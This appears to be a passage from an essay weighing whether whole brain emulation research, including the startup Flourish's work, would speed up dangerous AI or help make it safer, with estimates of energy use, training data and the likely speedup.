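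The largest investment in this idea is in the start-up Flourish. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the company raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos, at a value of $2.5 billion. That round exceeds ten years of the world's spending on brain emulation, by djbinder's estimate. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, a summary of a *Wired* article, the founder Thomas Reardon has hired more than 20 specialists, and the company is buying electron microscopes to look for the algorithms of cortical columns. It expects a full counterpart to the human brain to take seven to ten years. In the meantime, it is designing a memory modelled on the hippocampus, so that AI models could keep learning while people use them.

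The argument about energy in these reports needs some care, because the brain's advantage is modest or nonexistent on tasks such as writing a memo. A graphics chip draws about 30 times as much power as a brain, but it can serve many people at once. Suppose eight chips drawing 700 watts each produce 1,000 tokens a second for all their users. A 3,000-token memo then takes about 5 watt-hours, or about 160 if the model also produces 100,000 tokens of reasoning. A human brain uses 60 watt-hours in three hours of writing. These figures exclude the energy used to train the model and to run the rest of the human body.

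The comparison of how much language children and models need is more convincing, although RBC-Ukraine's figure of a few hundred thousand words for a child is too low. Children typically hear millions of words a year, and tens of millions by the time they start school. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, hundreds of thousands of times as much. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the models learn far more chemistry and law than any five-year-old knows, and children also learn from sight and touch. Still, people evidently learn some things from much less data, and nobody has fully explained how.

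The history of AI gives little support to the view that the explanation must come from brains. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* lists 20 important ideas in machine learning and rates how much each owed to neuroscience. Two owed a lot, the neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. Five had a weak connection, and 13 had none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. djbinder made the list with the AI model Claude, and it treats all 20 ideas as equally important, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But no idea on the list from after 1989 owed a lot to neuroscience. AI has also influenced neuroscience. Sutton published his method of learning from prediction errors in 1988, and Wolfram Schultz and colleagues showed in 1997 that dopamine neurons behave as if they use something similar.

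A supporter of Flourish could answer that AI took so little from brains because neuroscientists had so little to offer. That is fair, since in 2017 nobody had the male fly's connectome or recordings of millions of mouse neurons. But then whether better data would help can't be judged from AI's past.

Engineers are meanwhile working on the problem without scanning a brain. In November 2025, researchers at Google described Hope, an experimental language model in which some parts update quickly and others slowly, so that new information can last without overwriting old knowledge. They compared ordinary language models to people with amnesia and took some inspiration from how the brain changes at different speeds. They tested fairly small models, so it isn't clear how well the method would work in larger ones.

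Byrnes thinks the important gap is larger than memory. Somebody who seems to be Byrnes, commenting on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, calls language models virtuosos at applying existing knowledge and contrasts this with the cortex's ability to work out something new. That distinction has become hard to draw. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and revise programs, had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. AlphaEvolve relied on automatic checking of its proposals, which most human work doesn't allow, but its result wasn't in the training data.

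*Two neurosurgeons just raised $25 million betting brain cells can (someday) outcompute* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes a start-up that avoids the question, The Biological Computing Co. In 2021, its founders were feeding stock market data to a dish of living brain cells. If living cells have some special ability, a company could in principle use it before anyone knows what it is.

A fair test of the missing-mechanism claim would compare a mechanism taken from brain data with the best one engineers have designed, using the same computing power and training data. Flourish's memory system could provide such a test if the company publishes the results. Until then, there is good evidence that AI needs to learn better from experience, but little evidence that it needs neuroscience to do so.

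### Partial copies and the risk of faster AI

A faithful copy of a decent person would have human values without anyone having to define them. It could also think faster and perhaps improve itself, so some people hope that copies could protect humanity from other AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished copy might be very valuable. Its objection is to what researchers would produce on the way:

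1. Some parts of a brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so researchers will succeed with them at different times.
2. They will therefore have partial brain emulations long before they have a whole one. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron could count.
3. AI developers can take a useful part, make it larger and train it, without caring whether the result is human.
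4. Human values depend on many parts of the brain working properly together, so they will probably arrive late.
5. The research therefore speeds up dangerous AI unless it gets almost all the way to a human.

The author doubts that a project could avoid this by keeping its work secret for decades. Leaving out the learning rules would make the research safer, but a copy that couldn't learn would be hardly more useful than a language model.

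The author thinks using machine learning to fill gaps makes the problem worse. Finding a learning method that works is easier than finding the one humans use, and rewarding a model for being useful is easier than rewarding it for being human. Each gap that developers fill this way therefore makes the copy more capable but not much more like a person. The developers would also show AI companies how to turn parts of a brain into products.

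The fly models suggest that this depends on how tightly biology constrains the training. Lappalainen's network had to use the fly's wiring, and training made it more like a fly. The digital sphinx learned to walk convincingly with another animal's brain. A copy of a human brain would be somewhere between the two. Its makers could check its vision against recordings, but they would have nothing comparable for checking its conscience.

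One commenter replied that AI companies are already making rapid progress, so a few leaks from neuroscience would hardly matter. The author answered that a human copy wouldn't be much help against AI unless it could do something important that AI can't. If it could, its makers must have put that ability into a computer before they finished the copy, and others could take it. This reply is only about what a copy could do. A copy no more capable than the best AI might still be worth having if people had better reasons to trust it.

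### Would a brain-like AI be easier to trust?

The commenter who played down the leaks also guessed that even a chimpanzee's brain, copied and greatly enlarged, would be friendlier to humans than a scaled-up language model. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues argued more carefully that AI developers could learn from how the brain lets people cope with unfamiliar situations, cooperate and infer what others want. Their proposals include training AI on neural recordings and trying to infer the objectives that guide the brain's learning, neither of which requires copying a whole brain.

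Human values don't guarantee good behaviour. People with great power over others have often treated them badly, and a copy that could multiply and speed itself up might have more power than anyone in history. djbinder adds that small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, so making a copy much more intelligent could change its values too.

djbinder also argues that developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. The comparison is less favourable to language models if the person is a copy, since a computer could record every simulated neuron. But researchers have much more practice with language models, and can retrain one or test it millions of times without the ethical problems of doing the same to a copied human.

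### The case for mapping brains anyway

Byrnes proposed a narrower plan in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (April 2023). He divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and a "Steering Subsystem" that supplies innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company. The cortex seems to run roughly one learning algorithm throughout. The Steering Subsystem includes much of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and contains a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job.

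He wants AI researchers to know how the steering part makes people care about one another, because a future AI that learns like a brain will need drives of some kind. By the estimate in the comment that appears to be his, neuroscientists work out about ten of the groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups are worth studying first, though it wouldn't explain what they do.

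Byrnes thinks the risk is small because researchers have already studied pieces of cortex in great detail. Another map would add little that an AI company couldn't find elsewhere. But a company doesn't need to understand compassion to build a powerful AI, so it may never study it.

The essay's author isn't convinced. A whole-brain map would include the cortex, and publishing it would make partial copies easier to build. The author also suspects that research that avoids studying how intelligence works can't explain what keeps a mind's values stable as it learns and changes itself. But the two agree that projects aiming for a complete human copy are probably harmful, and the author concedes that mapping alone might help. They disagree mainly about how much sooner they would accept AI arriving in exchange for a better chance of making it safe.

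Researchers could probably avoid part of this dispute by mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first and leaving out the cortex. A human hypothalamus is about 4 cubic centimetres, which is a three-hundredth of the brain's volume and equal to about eight mouse brains. Researchers could not trace incoming fibres back to the cortex, and those fibres matter for how people's drives respond to what they know. But they would learn a good deal about the drives for much less money.

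### How much faster would AI become?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* tries to put a number on the harm. Let L be the years until human-level AI, F the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, S the yearly spending on relevant neuroscience, and I the size of a new investment in brain emulation. If the new money is as useful to AI as the rest, it brings human-level AI forward by

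L · F · I/(S · L) = F · I/S years

L cancels out, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but also makes the investment a smaller part of the total. With F at 3%, I at $100 million and S at about $1.4 billion, the result is 0.0021 years, or about 18 hours. djbinder gives a range of about five hours to four days.

The weak point is the assumption that emulation research helps AI only as much as average neuroscience does. The essay's concern is a rare success. If a $100 million project had a 1% chance of finding something that brought human-level AI forward by five years, the expected speedup would be 18 days. That is still modest, and most projects of that size would never get close to a working copy of a human brain. Flourish is harder to dismiss this way because it has five times as much money and is looking specifically for algorithms that would improve AI.
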